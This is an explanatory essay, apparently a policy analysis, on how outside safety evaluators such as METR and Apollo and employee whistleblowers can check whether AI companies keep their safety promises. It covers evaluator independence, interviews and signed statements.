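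The three asked OpenAI to keep one safety commitment, Altman's pledge of ongoing, employee-like access, but none of them accused it of breaking a particular one. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, although the access falls short of what Altman had promised.

They also feared that colleagues would stop talking to evaluators. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, and hears that it was because of how he communicated with METR, has reason to say less to the next evaluator. Employees who were sure what was allowed could carry on as before, but the three wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing". They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would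 also help OpenAI, which could enforce them without frightening people who follow them.

Nobody outside OpenAI has measured the effect on its staff. The new evaluators may be able to measure it by reporting how many employees agreed to speak to them and how many declined. For now, outsiders should assume that evaluators at OpenAI hear somewhat less from staff than they would have in September. Anthropic explicitly encourages its employees to share information, which should help its evaluators, though it doesn't prove that employees feel safe doing so.

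### How independent is METR?

Gyges argues that METR isn't independent, has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's people from auditing Anthropic.

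The financial objection is more complicated. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR also has other support, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Free tokens are a less worrying form of dependence than a fee, but evaluators who need them for their research would still not want to lose them.

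These ties give outsiders reason to discount METR's favorable verdicts more than its unfavorable ones. METR's statement that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold is credible partly because a friendly reviewer would have preferred not to make it. The ties may also help, since employees are probably more willing to confide in people they know.

Checking a specific promise takes far fewer people than observing everything a company does, because an evaluator can pick one model and find out when each test ran. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, which would be a decisive objection if METR had to observe everything. A company that doesn't know which promise the evaluators will check next has some reason to keep all of its promises.

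The objection about authority is the strongest. Bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank can't expel them, and they can punish it. Anthropic, by contrast, can end METR's access, and METR can't fine anyone or force an employee to answer. METR could announce its expulsion, which would embarrass the company and be a kind of warning. But evaluators who want to stay have a reason to be tactful, and a company could reduce their access gradually enough that no single step seemed worth a public fight.

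Anthropic accepts that the present arrangement is incomplete. In the long run, it wants a pooled fund or governments to pay evaluators, and it has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. In the meantime, it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, which is hard to reconcile with its view that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

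### Evaluators and insider warnings compared

| | Embedded evaluators | Insider warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad at Anthropic, limited to chosen projects at OpenAI. Both depend on the company's permission | Often narrow, but may include decisions and secrets that the company would never show an evaluator |
| Independence | No salary from the company in METR's case, but social ties and a wish to keep access | Current staff depend on the company. Former staff depend on it less, but may hold shares or a grudge |
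| Continuity | Can return to the same question, for as long as the contract lasts | Usually a single disclosure, often months late |
| Expertise | Strong on testing models, weaker on the company's history and habits | Strong on the employee's own work, often weak on the rest |
| Power to publish | A negotiated right, subject to redaction | No permission needed, but little legal protection for going public |

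Evaluators have a clear advantage over employees in confirming that a company has kept its promise, because a single employee can rarely do so. An evaluator can report that a team checked every test the company promised to run on a model and found them all complete. If the team had the access it says it had, that report is much better evidence than a year without leaks.

Employees have an advantage over embedded evaluators when the company wants to hide something from the evaluators. Evaluators with access like a risk team's won't necessarily be in the meeting where top executives decide to continue past a danger threshold. The information that companies withhold can also matter. The Information's article was about architectures that might make models harder to monitor, and architecture is one of the subjects Anthropic doesn't share with METR unless someone approves an exception. That story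 reached the public through a leak at OpenAI.

The public can also check evaluators' reports and employees' warnings against each other. If evaluators report that a company kept its promise and an employee later proves otherwise, the public learns that the company broke its promise and that the evaluators may have had too little access to notice. A company that knows its employees can speak out also has less reason to deceive its evaluators.

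### Confidential interviews

An evaluator can question employees directly instead of waiting for them to volunteer information. An employee who might never have contacted a journalist must then answer, refuse or lie. Many people who wouldn't volunteer a damaging fact also wouldn't lie about it if asked.

Evaluators are much more likely to find witnesses if they interview people who worked on the relevant tests. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and ten of them know that it skipped a test on a model. If evaluators interview 15 employees at random, they have only about a 5% chance of meeting any of the ten. If all ten are among the 40 people who worked on testing that model, and evaluators choose 15 at random from those 40, the chance is over 99%, and they will meet about four witnesses on average. If each of those four independently has a 50% chance of telling the truth, the chance that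 at least one does is about 94%. If the same four were not interviewed, and each independently had a 5% chance of coming forward within a year, the chance that at least one would expose the breach is about 19%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evaluators should choose whom to interview and work from a list of who did what. Evaluators could hide who their sources are by seeing many employees for the same length of time, as Baker and colleagues suggest for treaties.

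Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is understandable, because an employee may be mistaken or misunderstand a project, and an evaluator who published every remark would spread false alarms. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew that fact, OpenAI could probably work out who had told Apollo.

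Using the interview as a lead is safer. An employee might tell Apollo to compare the access records for March with the test results. If Apollo finds a conflict between them, its report can rely on the files, and the company may never know that an employee suggested the comparison. This works only if the relevant records were kept and the evaluators can access them.

### Signed statements

Evaluators can also ask the company for a written statement. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an "assurance checklist" to have OpenAI confirm facts that METR could not observe. Sato, writing for METR, said that the published evaluation left out some details and the specific wording of the checklist. METR said that this did not affect its conclusions. The wording matters to outsiders because a company that has broken a precise promise can still truthfully sign a vague statement.

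A useful statement would be narrow and signed by the person who did the work. Ana and Ben, the employees in the earlier example who each knew one of the two dates, could each sign a statement giving that date and the exact build of the model. Neither would have to know what the company had promised or accuse anybody, and an evaluator who read both statements could see the breach. Few other methods get around compartmentalization without ending it.

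A refusal to sign can also be informative. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest to something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company could make its refusals meaningless by declining often, citing confidentiality, so evaluators should ask every company for the same short list of statements and publish which ones each company signed. Readers could then ask a company why it confirmed nine dates but refused to confirm the tenth.

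Signatures don't stop people from lying, and managers may pressure staff to sign. American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally since 2002, and accounting fraud has continued. But being asked to sign makes an employee check the facts. Someone who had never thought about whether the tests finished on time has to look up the date, and if a manager then asks for a different date, the employee is a witness to that request.
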